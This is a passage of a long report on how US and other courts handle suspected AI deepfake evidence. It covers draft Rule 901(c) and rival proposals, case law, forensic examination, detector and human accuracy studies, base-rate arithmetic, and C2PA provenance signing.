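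The draft is also limited to fakes made with *generative AI*, which it defines as a system that imitates the features of its input data to create synthetic content. The definition comes from a 2023 executive order that the next president revoked. The committee chose the narrower term partly because of a report by the law professor Rebecca Delfino, who warned that "artificial intelligence" alone could cover an automatic transcript or a security video that someone had merely sharpened.

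However, an opponent may be able to show that a recording is false without knowing how someone made it. A voice message spliced together by hand would still have to meet only the low standard, though it would mislead a jury just as badly. Judge James Dever, who chairs the parent committee, asked why the new burden should not apply to every alleged forgery. Capra was reluctant because that would change settled law in many areas, including the authentication of social media posts, and he thinks other fakes are easier to detect. A reasonable compromise might be to apply the new burden to all recordings alleged to be fabricated and keep the present rule for written documents, which would also mean judges did not have to hear arguments about what counts as AI.

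In criminal cases the higher standard could keep useful evidence from the defence. Suppose a defendant offers a video placing him elsewhere, and prosecutors produce some evidence that it is fake. If the judge thinks the video is 40 per cent likely to be genuine, the draft would exclude it, even though a 40 per cent chance of a true alibi should be more than enough for a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution gives defendants a right to a meaningful opportunity to present a complete defence, so a strict reading of the draft would invite an appeal. The committee discussed the reverse situation, in which the defence surprises prosecutors at trial with a deepfake that incriminates their own witness. One member thought the rule would upset the balance between the two sides. Another replied that it would help prosecutors by giving them more information and the protection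 of the higher standard.

Requiring notice may also work badly in criminal trials. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse defendants from giving it, because judges dislike making the defence reveal its strategy. Other members thought lawyers could raise the issue in ordinary pretrial motions. They agreed that the notice need not be in writing.

Finally, the rule doesn't help when a judge grants a temporary restraining order before the other person has heard about the case, as often happens, because nobody is there to make the initial showing. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. A judge would sign the restraining order "every single time", he said. The judge can still ask to see the message on the phone that received it and set an early date for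 the other person to respond.

### Three other proposals

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer, have proposed a different second step. Once the opponent shows that a jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated the item, the proponent would have to show that "its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect" on the opponent. *The End of Reality?* (2025), from NAPCO, a US association of court leaders, quotes this wording.

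A balancing test is attractive because it takes account of what is at stake. If three neighbours saw the builder leave out the steel, a doubtful video that supports their account can do little harm, but if the video is the only evidence against him, a mistake about it could decide the case. The committee's draft would treat the two situations alike, because its only test is whether the video is more likely than not genuine.

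But the value of a recording as evidence depends mainly on whether it is genuine, so the judge would have to estimate that anyway, with no standard for how sure to be. The balancing test gives the least guidance when a video is the only evidence in a case, because the video is then both most valuable and most dangerous. The proposal is also harsher than Rule 403, which excludes evidence only if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The proposal drops "unfair" and "substantially" and reverses the burden. A judge could read it as allowing the exclusion of a probably genuine video because it is so damaging, which cannot be what Grimm and Grossman intend.

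Delfino would go further and have judges decide authenticity instead of juries. She told Law360, in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that studies are beginning to show that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. A judge can also hear experts before the jury sees anything, which matters because jurors may find it hard to disregard a vivid video even after being shown that it is false.

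Judges are not necessarily better than jurors at spotting fakes. The judge in *Mendones* caught two crude videos but could not investigate other suspect exhibits. Capra expects judges to improve because they will see many disputes, whereas most jurors see one, but there have been so few disputes that judges have had little practice. The stronger objection is that if the whole case against an accused person is a video, deciding that it is genuine comes close to deciding that he is guilty, which is the jury's job. Delfino said that the committee dismissed her idea "out of hand", but its draft adopts part of it. The judge would have to be convinced before the jury saw a credibly disputed recording, and the jury would still make the final decision about any recording the judge admitted.

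Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, argued in a 2020 law review article that courts should not raise the standard for authenticating evidence. She wrote that they had already dealt with doctored photographs and faked social media pages under the existing rules. A higher standard would, in her view, make honest parties spend more to prove that their evidence is genuine, and would most hurt those who can't afford an expert.

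The law professor Edward Cheng develops the argument in an essay that Capra's memorandum reprints. He writes that people trusted video because it was hard to fake, and will stop trusting it if faking becomes easy. They will then judge a recording by its source, such as the witness who presents it, much as they judge a spoken account. Jurors overrate eyewitness identifications too, and courts generally deal with that through cross-examination and expert evidence instead of special admissibility rules.

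Capra answers that jurors will be fooled in the meantime, perhaps for a long time. He also objects that a general distrust of video doesn't help anyone tell a false video from a true one. This second objection is weaker, since Cheng expects jurors to tell them apart by asking where each came from. But relying on the source can fail, because an honest witness may pass on a file that somebody else forged. The homeowner in the example may sincerely believe the video she received is genuine. Cross-examining her would show that she doesn't know who made it, but not whether the builder said the words.

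The committee's draft seems the best of the four approaches for civil cases. It keeps the present rule for the great majority of recordings, which nobody has reason to doubt, and requires more proof only when there is evidence of a fake. Pfefferkorn's point about cost still applies in those cases, but a judge could reduce the cost by ordering the parties to share an expert or by accepting good evidence of the file's origin without an expert.

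### Why the committee is still waiting

In earlier memoranda, Capra had doubted that the rule would be used much, because he had found no reported cases. By April 2026 he had found several, and he argued for publishing the draft. He said that rule-making is slow and that the committee could withdraw the rule after the comment period if few deepfakes appeared. Furman added that state courts often copy the federal rules and may face the problem first, especially in family cases. The federal public defender on the committee also wanted to publish the draft.

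Other members thought that judges had long experience with forgery and could use the existing rules, and that most people should be deterred because presenting a deepfake is a crime. One asked whether a judge could apply the draft's two steps now. Another said no, because Rule 901 requires only the low standard. That is true of the second step, but a judge can already demand some evidence before holding a hearing on an alleged fake, as the judges in several of these cases effectively did.

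The Department of Justice was the firmest opponent of the draft. Shapiro said that it might encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, which would delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. She also argued that how well detectors perform against generators could be quite different in two years. Her colleague Kira Antell described a survey the department was preparing for administrative law judges, who hear disputes over matters such as disability and veterans' benefits. Many people who appear before them have no lawyer, and may submit medical reports forged with AI or an ordinary word processor. The department wanted to find out whether the difference matters to the judges, and expected results in September.

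Members were divided, and only fifteen judges in the federal survey had reported a deepfake challenge, so Furman proposed a conference with outside experts instead of a vote on publication. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes its purpose as deciding whether the drafts of Rules 707 and 901(c) are needed and, if so, how to make them workable.

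The conference took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for American courts to determine whether audio and video recordings are genuine. Both companies have released video generators, so they know the technology well, but they also have an interest in how courts treat it.

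Their warning supports both sides of the argument. If nobody can reliably spot a fake, Rule 901's low standard does very little to protect jurors. But an opponent would then struggle to produce the evidence that draft Rule 901(c) requires at the first step, as Shapiro objected in May. The warning is therefore a better argument for examining where a file came from than for either version of the rule.

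Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Officials do not appear to have published a decision to abandon Rule 901(c). In May, Furman said that the rule could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest if the committee published it that summer. The committee did not, so the earliest date is now probably December 2029. Until then, federal judges will decide these disputes under the current rule.

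### Louisiana, California and Canada

A 2025 Louisiana law, Act 250, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. Lawyers can face contempt proceedings and professional discipline if they offer evidence that they knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated and do not disclose this. The law does not change the standard for admitting evidence.

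One clear advantage of this approach over draft Rule 901(c) is that somebody has to check the recording before the other side has found anything wrong. In the collapsed-wall example, the homeowner's lawyer would have to ask who sent the video and whether the original exists. But the duty falls on lawyers, so it would not have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves. Judges will also have to decide what diligence requires of a lawyer whose client has only a forwarded clip and cannot afford an expert.

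In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 11, a bill that would have required the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to study AI's effect on evidence and develop any rules needed to assess claims of fabrication. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The council had already adopted a rule that year on how judges and court staff use generative AI, but that rule does not help a judge decide whether a litigant's video is real.

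Judges can already use two short guides, or bench cards, from a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. Thomson Reuters says the project distinguishes AI evidence that a party openly acknowledges, such as an animated reconstruction of an accident, from evidence that a party passes off as untouched. For the second kind, the guidance advises judges to ask where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it, and what else supports it, according to an NBC News report in the committee's papers. Judges can ask these questions without a new rule, whether or not the party has a lawyer.

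Canada's initial standard is about as low as that of the United States. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs evidence that could support a finding that the document is what it is purported to be. The party must usually also show the integrity of the system that recorded or stored the document, though the Act presumes this in some circumstances, such as when the computer was working properly.

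For video, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Nikolovski* (1996) that a tape is admissible once someone establishes that it has not been altered and that it shows the scene of the crime. The Alberta Court of Appeal held in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), however, that a party need not prove that a recording is unaltered, as long as it is a substantially accurate and fair depiction of what happened. That test suits AI fairly well because a judge can accept footage that software has brightened and reject footage in which software has invented a face, without defining either technology.

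The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on AI mainly cover how courts may use it in their own work. They warn judges not to delegate their decisions to software, but leave disputed recordings to the ordinary law of evidence.

### Genuine recordings and the liar's dividend

Courts also have to protect genuine recordings from false doubts. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a person gains by calling real evidence fake when everyone knows fakes exist. Heaton and colleagues report that defence lawyers have begun to use what people call "the deepfake defense". Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated images, told Axios in *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could attack genuine police body-camera footage this way, and that the tactic might work where people distrust the police.

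A man in Philadelphia has since alleged, in *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, that the authorities convicted him with body-camera video that AI had manipulated. A federal judge disposed of the case in 2026 without deciding whether the video was genuine, because some of the man's claims were filed too late and others needed a different kind of proceeding.

Draft Rule 901(c) would not directly stop a lawyer from raising doubts in front of a jury. Instead, the committee's note relies on two powers judges already have and cites a case for each.

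The first is the power to exclude misleading evidence under Rule 403. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easily someone could fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, upheld that decision because the defence had not tried to connect the demonstration with the messages in the case. A face-swap demonstration would be open to the same objection today. It would show only that fakes are possible, which most jurors probably know, and it might make them distrust every recording they see.

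Judges can also control what lawyers say in argument. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told a New York jury, without evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the federal trial court set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial, saying that lawyers may not make remarks so inflammatory or unsupported that they affect the integrity of the trial. A new trial is a strong remedy, but it put the plaintiff to the expense of a second trial. A ruling before the first trial on what counsel could argue would have been much cheaper.

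In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a prosecution for sexual abuse, the Iowa Court of Appeals held that circumstantial evidence had properly authenticated a video that appeared to show Amyda committing the abuse. Amyda argued before and throughout the trial that the video might be a deepfake, but he pointed to nothing that supported his theory, and the court wrote that "bare conjecture is not enough". The judges also saw no hint in the video that it was artificial.

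So far this is what draft Rule 901(c) would require. But the Iowa judges also treated the possibility of a deepfake as a question of how much weight the video deserved, and Amyda had been able to argue to the jury, without any evidence, that it was fake. A federal judge in California did something similar in *United States v. Martinez* (2026). Martinez wanted to inspect the government's wiretap equipment to show that AI had altered his calls. The judge refused but said he could make his arguments to the jury. Capra thinks this is backwards, because juries should not hear unsupported claims. The refusal also made it harder for Martinez to find evidence for his claim, if there was any.

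Judges need to be careful about limiting what the defence can argue in a criminal trial, because an accused person does not have to prove that a recording is fake and can rely on any reasonable doubt about it. If the police never collected the phone that made a video, or nobody can account for the two days before they received it, defence counsel should be able to point this out and invite the jury to doubt the video. But *Peterson* and *Lee* give judges good grounds to stop counsel from telling jurors to disbelieve a video simply because AI can fake anything, since that argument is not based on the facts of the case.

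The party offering a genuine recording can make a claim of fabrication less likely to succeed. Before trial, its lawyer should ask the other side whether it disputes authenticity and on what basis. If the other side says only that deepfakes exist, the lawyer can ask the judge to bar anyone from suggesting fabrication to the jury without first showing the judge some evidence of it. Calling the person who made the recording also helps, even if a certificate under Rule 902 would be enough, because jurors may trust a form less than a witness who has answered questions.

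Of the 2026 decisions described here, only *Matter of M.S.* kept a recording out because of a possible deepfake. The other claims failed, although some required the other side to use an expert or the court to hold a hearing. These decisions cover only disputes that led to a written ruling Capra happened to find. They can't show how many jurors have privately decided that a genuine video might be fake, or how many parties have not offered a genuine recording as evidence because they could not afford to defend it.

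## What forensic tests can and cannot prove

A party who wants to challenge or defend a recording can hire a forensic examiner to look for traces that a camera, an editing program or an AI generator left in the file. These traces can reveal a good deal about the file's history, but less about whether the recorded event took place. The copy that reaches court has often lost many of them.

### What an examiner looks for

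A video file contains the picture, the sound and a set of blocks that describe them. Phone models and programs arrange these blocks differently, so the examiner records test clips on the same phone model and software version and compares their structure with that of the disputed file. A mismatch shows that something rewrote the file after the phone made it. A forger's editing program could have done this, but so could a cloud backup or the phone's own trimming tool. A match suggests that nobody re-saved the file, although a skilled forger can imitate the structure as well as the metadata.

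A camera compresses a picture by dividing it into small blocks and rounding off fine detail. If someone edits the picture and saves it again, the second rounding leaves a pattern that software can measure. When one part of a picture has a different compression history from the rest, somebody probably pasted it in. The test is much less useful against a picture made entirely by an AI generator, because every part of it has the same history.

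Camera sensors also have small flaws that make some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others, which leaves a faint pattern of *sensor noise* in every picture. An examiner can estimate the pattern from a few dozen pictures taken with a phone, then look for it in the disputed recording. This can link the recording to one phone, not just to a model, but the examiner needs the phone or pictures known to have come from it. Recent phones merge several exposures and stabilise their video, which can hide the pattern or occasionally cause a false match.

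If the video in which the builder appears to admit leaving out the steel matched a foreman's phone, that would be strong evidence that the phone's camera recorded it. But as with the iPhone in *Mendones*, someone could have used the phone to film a deepfake on a screen.

Examiners can check whether the lighting and geometry in a picture are consistent. If the scene has one light source, such as a lamp or the sun, straight lines drawn from each shadow through the object that cast it should all meet at that source. Parallel edges, such as the sides of a corridor, should converge on one point. If either set of lines clearly doesn't meet, the picture is probably a composite or AI-generated, provided the examiner is right about which edges are parallel and how many lights there were. Consistent shadows prove little, because a face swap doesn't change the shadows in the room.

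An examiner can measure a voice's pitch, pronunciation and resonance and compare them with known samples. But a clone may match those samples too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. Background sound can be more useful. A cut may interrupt an echo or the faint hum of mains electricity. The frequency of that hum drifts slightly, so if someone has logged the local grid's frequency, an examiner can sometimes work out when a recording was made.

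Finally, the examiner may run a *trained detector*, software that has learned from labelled examples to score files for signs of AI. It often produces a score without an explanation that anyone can check.

### What is left after sharing and re-recording

Messaging services usually compress a video again before delivering it, and a forger can alter the recording further by filming it off a screen or replaying the voice through a loudspeaker.

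| Trace | After a messaging app | After re-recording |
|---|---|---|
| File structure and metadata | Mostly replaced, unless the sender attached the original as a document | Replaced by those of the second device |
| Compression history | Weakened or lost | Lost |
| Sensor noise | Weakened, sometimes still usable | Mostly replaced by the second camera's pattern |
| Shadows and perspective | Survive | Survive, if the examiner allows for the second camera's angle |
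| Mains hum | Sometimes survives | May survive, mixed with hum from the second room |
| Traces of voice synthesis | Weakened | Weakened further by echo |

Re-recording also adds traces, such as screen flicker or a second echo. An examiner who finds them can tell the court that the exhibit is a recording of a recording, and the party offering it should have to explain where the first recording is.

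Lawyers can accidentally destroy forensic traces in a file. *A Federal Judge and Legal Experts Reveal How to Detect and Challenge* (Nextpoint, 2026) reports panelists' advice to collect files in their original format, record hashes immediately and avoid any step that re-encodes a file. Putting a clip into presentation software may re-encode it, so the examiner should get the original even if the jury watches a copy.

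It is less clear how much compression harms trained detectors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most free detectors. By contrast, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, found that most detectors' scores barely changed when they blurred, rotated or further compressed political deepfakes from social media. They suggest that most of the damage had already occurred on the way to social media. The second result should therefore not reassure a court much, because the court's copy may already be damaged in the same way.

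### Detectors on material from real use

Developers have often tested detectors on fakes made in a laboratory, on which the detectors score highly. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on those scores by testing detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. When given one fake and one genuine video, a leading free detector rated the fake as more suspicious 96 per cent of the time on older collections but 63 per cent of the time on the new one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

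Commercial tools did better. The best correctly classified about 78 per cent of videos, 82 per cent of images and 89 per cent of audio clips. The audio figure probably overstates the tools' accuracy, because when no source could settle whether a clip was fake, the team labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

The tools in that test date from December 2024, and the gap has since narrowed. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81 per cent on the images by tuning a free detector more carefully.

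Fake video has remained harder to detect than fake images. Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from an archive of political deepfakes and genuine files that people had called fake. The best image tool, from Reality Defender, was right 93.5 per cent of the time. The best of the three video tools was right 77 per cent of the time. Labelling every video fake would have scored higher, because most of the videos were fake. Hive's tool classified about two thirds of the fake videos as real. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 per cent, but four of the nine image tools scored below 65 per cent.

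*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accuracy figure means little without the two error rates behind it. The researchers ran 36 detectors on 79 fake and 21 genuine images, which they had chosen to be difficult. These are the results for the five commercial tools and, for comparison, a rule that needs no software.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged | Right overall |
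|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99 per cent | 14 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Reality Defender | 84 per cent | 10 per cent | 85 per cent |
| TruthScan | 35 per cent | None | 49 per cent |
| Hive | 30 per cent | None | 45 per cent |
| Sightengine | 25 per cent | None | 41 per cent |
| Calling every image fake | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 79 per cent |

Hive's image tool missed 70 per cent of the fakes here, but only 18.5 per cent in the test by Lin and colleagues. The companies may have changed their tools between the two tests, and the images were different. Most of those in the 2026 test were no more than 256 pixels on their longer side, and images lose much of the fine detail that detectors use at that size. Neither figure is a general error rate for Hive's tool, so an expert who quotes one should explain why the disputed file resembles the images in that test.

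*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to video testimony. It uses five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at an official event or in a studio. Of these, 271 are genuine and 2,420 come from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The best of nine research detectors trained on older fakes ranked a fake above a genuine clip 70 per cent of the time, and several performed close to chance. One detector scored 93 per cent against one generator and no better than chance against another.

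Retraining on newer fakes helped, but not reliably. After Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, it scored at least 93 per cent against three commercial generators it had never seen. It stayed at 70 per cent against a fourth, and retraining on a different generator's clips lowered its average. So a good detector for recent video is possible, but nobody can assume it will work on the next generator. The test did not include commercial detectors, and its clips were silent, so it can't show what an examiner might learn from a long recording with sound.

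Chandra and colleagues argue that trained people are still better than software at spotting fakes. Their seven analysts searched for the original source of each file, then looked for faults such as lips that did not match the sound. The team leader rechecked about a tenth of the files and disagreed with the original labels for 6.6 per cent of videos, 7.9 per cent of audio clips and 9 per cent of images, mostly over whether to call a file "unknown". The researchers infer from this that analysts are at least 90 per cent accurate, but two analysts can agree and both be wrong. Searching for the source also works best for public figures, because a private phone video of a builder, for example, may never have appeared online.

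### How well people do

The study most directly relevant to courts is *The Authentication Illusion*, by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University. Its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text.

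People too often accepted fake images and audio and rejected genuine video and text. Legal training did not help, and confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy, since people were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

Participants scored worse than chance, which suggests that some of the items were misleading, perhaps genuine clips that happened to look artificial. The test had only 28 items across four media, so a handful of misleading ones could move the average. The exact score therefore matters less than the finding that judges and lawyers had no advantage.

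In other studies, people did somewhat better than chance, but not well enough to settle a case. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the kind of photographs that people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Each person judged ten genuine pictures and ten AI-made ones. They were right 64.8 per cent of the time, but were effectively guessing against the two best generators. They also rejected 51 per cent of the genuine receipts. Taking longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72 per cent of the time and the slowest fifth 61 per cent, probably because hard pictures took longer.

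Confident people were more often right in this study, but not in the Florida one. A judge therefore can't know in advance whether confidence indicates accuracy.

A rule of thumb learned from one set of fakes may be wrong for another. In the *DF26* test, an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, identified 52.6 per cent of the fake clips and 76 per cent of the genuine ones. They had particular trouble with clips that a generator had animated from a real frame. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found the opposite with film scenes, historical footage and landscapes. Their 87 participants identified 79 per cent of the clips animated from a still picture but 43 per cent of those made from a text description.

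People may also be losing trust in genuine recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 listening test with 1,768 people and fake voices from 138 systems. Listeners caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in 2021, but the share of genuine recordings they recognised fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Newer collections of genuine speech may explain part of the fall. The researchers' detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but only about 84 per cent against the type of system that now dominates free voice cloning.

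### Leaving the decision to judges and juries

These studies are good evidence that watching or listening to a recording is a poor way to decide whether it is genuine. Juries may still be able to decide, because a trial can supply evidence that the participants didn't have, such as who filmed the clip and how that person answers questions. If jurors learn that the builder was on a flight that day, that is better evidence than how his face looks in the recording.

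The Florida results support doubts that judges are better than jurors at spotting fakes. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal court in western Texas told the panel described by Nextpoint that he is "not any smarter than the 12 people in the jury" at telling whether someone has distorted an image. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) nonetheless argues that well-informed judges can manage disputes over AI evidence under the existing rules.

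Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would go further and change the rule so that, if an opponent gives a specific reason to believe AI generated or materially altered an item, the proponent must show that it is more likely than not authentic. The opponent's threshold seems easier to meet than the one in draft Rule 901(c), which requires evidence that could persuade a reasonable jury. This would help an opponent who has noticed something wrong but can't yet inspect the original. The higher standard for the proponent would also make genuine recordings more expensive to defend.

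A jury instruction warning that fakes are now very convincing could make jurors reject more genuine recordings without helping them identify false ones. It would be better to tell jurors to ask who made a recording, how it reached the court and what else supports it, and not to rely on how it looks or sounds.

### Why a flag needs a reason for suspicion

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files. The chance that a flagged file is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the files tested, so it is not necessarily 90 per cent. The sums below are for 10,000 files.

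| | If 1 per cent are fake | If 30 per cent are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 100 | 3,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Genuine files | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Genuine files flagged | 495 | 350 |
| All flagged files | 585 | 3,050 |
| Share of flagged files that are fake | 90 ÷ 585 = about 15 per cent | 2,700 ÷ 3,050 = about 89 per cent |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. In the first, most of its flags are false alarms because genuine files far outnumber fake ones. The same is true of the identity checks on remote witnesses.

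The same calculation is quicker with odds. The test is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as to flag a genuine file (90 ÷ 5), so a flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or a 15 per cent probability. Odds of 30 to 70 become 540 to 70, or 89 per cent.

The builder's flight records therefore matter even to the person reading the detector's output. They raise the odds that the video is fake before the test is run, and a flag then strengthens an already strong case. Those starting odds come from evidence about the case, which the judge or jury must weigh. An examiner should report how much more often the tool flags fakes than genuine files, not the probability that this video is fake.

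Nobody knows what share of the recordings presented in court are fake, but it will be higher among those that someone has good reason to dispute than among all recordings.

The evidence behind the suspicion must also be independent of the test. If the builder objects because the mouth moves strangely, and the detector reacts to the same movement, the flag adds less evidence than the multiplication suggests. Flight records are independent because the detector doesn't analyze them.

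A clean result must also be weighed against how common fakes are. A tool might catch 30 per cent of fakes and never flag a genuine file, roughly as Hive's did in the *VendorBench-100* test. If 30 per cent of 10,000 files are fake, the tool passes all 7,000 genuine files and 2,100 fakes. A file that passes still has a 23 per cent chance of being fake, down from 30 per cent before the test, so the homeowner could not honestly present a pass as proof that her video is genuine.

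### What to ask before admitting a result

An examiner who interprets a detector's score is giving expert evidence, which the judge can admit only after finding the method reliable under Rule 702. The party challenging the result should press for answers on these points.

- What are the two error rates, and how many files do they come from? TruthScan flagged none of 21 genuine images, but a tool that wrongly flags 13 per cent of genuine images would still get through 21 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty.
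- Were the test files like this one? The examiner should be able to describe their length, language, compression and age. Chandra and colleagues found that background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18 percentage points, mainly because they missed more fakes.
- Who chose the score at which the tool calls a file fake? In the 2026 image test, TruthScan ranked fakes above genuine images 92 per cent of the time but caught only 35 per cent of them at the cut-off the researchers used. Changing the cut-off after seeing the result would let the examiner choose the answer.
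- Which other tools did the examiner run? If five independent tools each wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine files, at least one will flag a given genuine file 23 per cent of the time. The report should include every result.

The other side also needs access to the original file and the tool's name, version, settings and full output, and it should be able to run the tool itself. A practical test is to record several dozen genuine clips on the same model of phone, send them through the same messaging app and count how many the tool flags. This costs little and measures false alarms on files like the disputed one, but it doesn't show how many fakes the tool misses.

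Companies may resist independent testing of their tools. Contracts required Chandra and colleagues to hide which commercial tool earned which score. A judge can limit who sees confidential details, but if the company won't allow any independent test, the judge has a good reason to exclude the result. Lawyers should read a tool's terms before uploading anything. TrueMedia.org, the free service that supplied much of the 2024 collection, warned users that what they shared would not be private.

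General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for forensic tests. Tan and colleagues showed four of them the same evidence photographs. The chatbots never labelled a genuine picture fake, but on average they detected only 6 per cent of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect, and they were less accurate when they reported higher confidence. Newer models may do better, but until someone has tested them on similar files, a chatbot's assessment that a photograph looks real is almost no evidence that it is.

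### Who pays for an examiner

American parties normally pay for their own experts, and private examiners commonly charge by the hour, so even a simple examination can cost more than a small claim is worth. In federal civil cases, Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert and divide the fee between the parties, but this helps little if neither has money. Public funds can pay for an expert when a criminal defendant can't afford one and shows a need. People without lawyers in family or housing disputes usually have no equivalent.

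There may also be too few examiners. Judge Rodriguez asked the panel whether there were enough experts and what they would cost, in a system "already bloated with expenses". He expects many disputes to surface before trial, when lawyers can ask for the device and the original file. He was less sure how a judge would handle an expensive deepfake on which two experts disagreed.

Courts can save money by ordering the cheaper steps first, such as having the homeowner produce the original copy and the builder produce the flight records. They can then use a shared examiner only if those steps don't settle the matter. Each side should still be able to question the examiner.

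The Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder reported in November 2025 that American courts lack consistent rules for storing, presenting and using video. According to the university, the lab's main proposals are specialised training for judges, clear instructions for jurors, long-term storage for video evidence and safeguards for admitting AI-based evidence. The lab also asks technology companies to make fakes easier to detect without exposing people who film anonymously, such as whistleblowers.

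Storage may be the most useful of these for forensic work. If a court keeps only a compressed copy, an examiner can't recover the traces lost in compression, and an appeal may come years later, when better tools exist. Training judges to spot visual faults is less promising because those faults disappear quickly as generators improve. It would be more useful to teach judges the calculation above and the questions to ask an expert.

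Sandra Ristovska, who directs the lab, also warns of unequal access, because not everyone can afford software that makes a recording clearer, and some judges allow it while others don't. Access to deepfake detection is unequal in the same way. Public testing would help the poorer side most, since one published set of error rates can serve thousands of cases. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology already runs a deepfake evaluation programme called Guardians of Forensic Evidence, and the federal government's AI Action Plan asks it to consider turning the programme into a formal guideline. To be useful in court, the guideline would need to cover files sent through messaging apps, and the institute would have to repeat the tests as new generators appear.

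## What signed records and digital credentials can prove

A *provenance record* is signed data attached to a file that states where the file came from and how people or programs have changed it. A camera can attach one during recording, whereas forensic examiners rely on traces left in the file unintentionally. Digital identity cards work in much the same way as provenance records, but the issuer signs facts about a person.

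### Signing a picture of three pixels

Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with brightness values of 12, 7 and 5. A simple hash could add the values and keep the last digit. The total is 24, so the hash is 4. If someone changes the 7 to a 9, the total becomes 26 and the hash becomes 6.

To sign the hash, the camera needs two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33. The camera raises the hash to the seventh power (4⁷ = 16,384), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 16, which is the signature. Anyone checking the picture raises 16 to the third power (4,096), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. The altered picture has a hash of 6, so it fails the check, and a forger without the private key can't calculate a new signature.

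These numbers are far too small to be secure. A forger could change the 7 to an 8 and the 5 to a 4 without affecting the total, and anyone could work out the private key by trial and error. Real hashes and keys are long enough to make both attacks impractical.

The check shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact picture, but not who signed it. To find that out, the checker needs a *certificate*, in which an organisation the checker trusts vouches that the public key belongs to a particular company or device.

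### From a camcorder to a courtroom

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. A television reporter could use the Sony PXW-Z300, a news camcorder that signs video, to film the builder saying that he left out the steel.

1. The camcorder hashes the footage, adds statements about how and on what device it made the recording, and signs the result. The record is bound to the footage from the start, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Verified Video*.
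2. A time-stamping service signs a statement that the record existed at a certain time. C2PA (2025) explains that a camera without an internet connection can get this later, if its certificate has not expired.
3. A producer cuts the 20-minute interview to 40 seconds. Editing software that supports the standard checks the camcorder's record, notes the result, and signs a new record that describes the cut and lists the interview as its source.
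4. The homeowner's lawyer opens the clip in a *validator*, a program that recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means the record and the file are intact, and "trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. A lawyer should therefore find out which result the validator gave.

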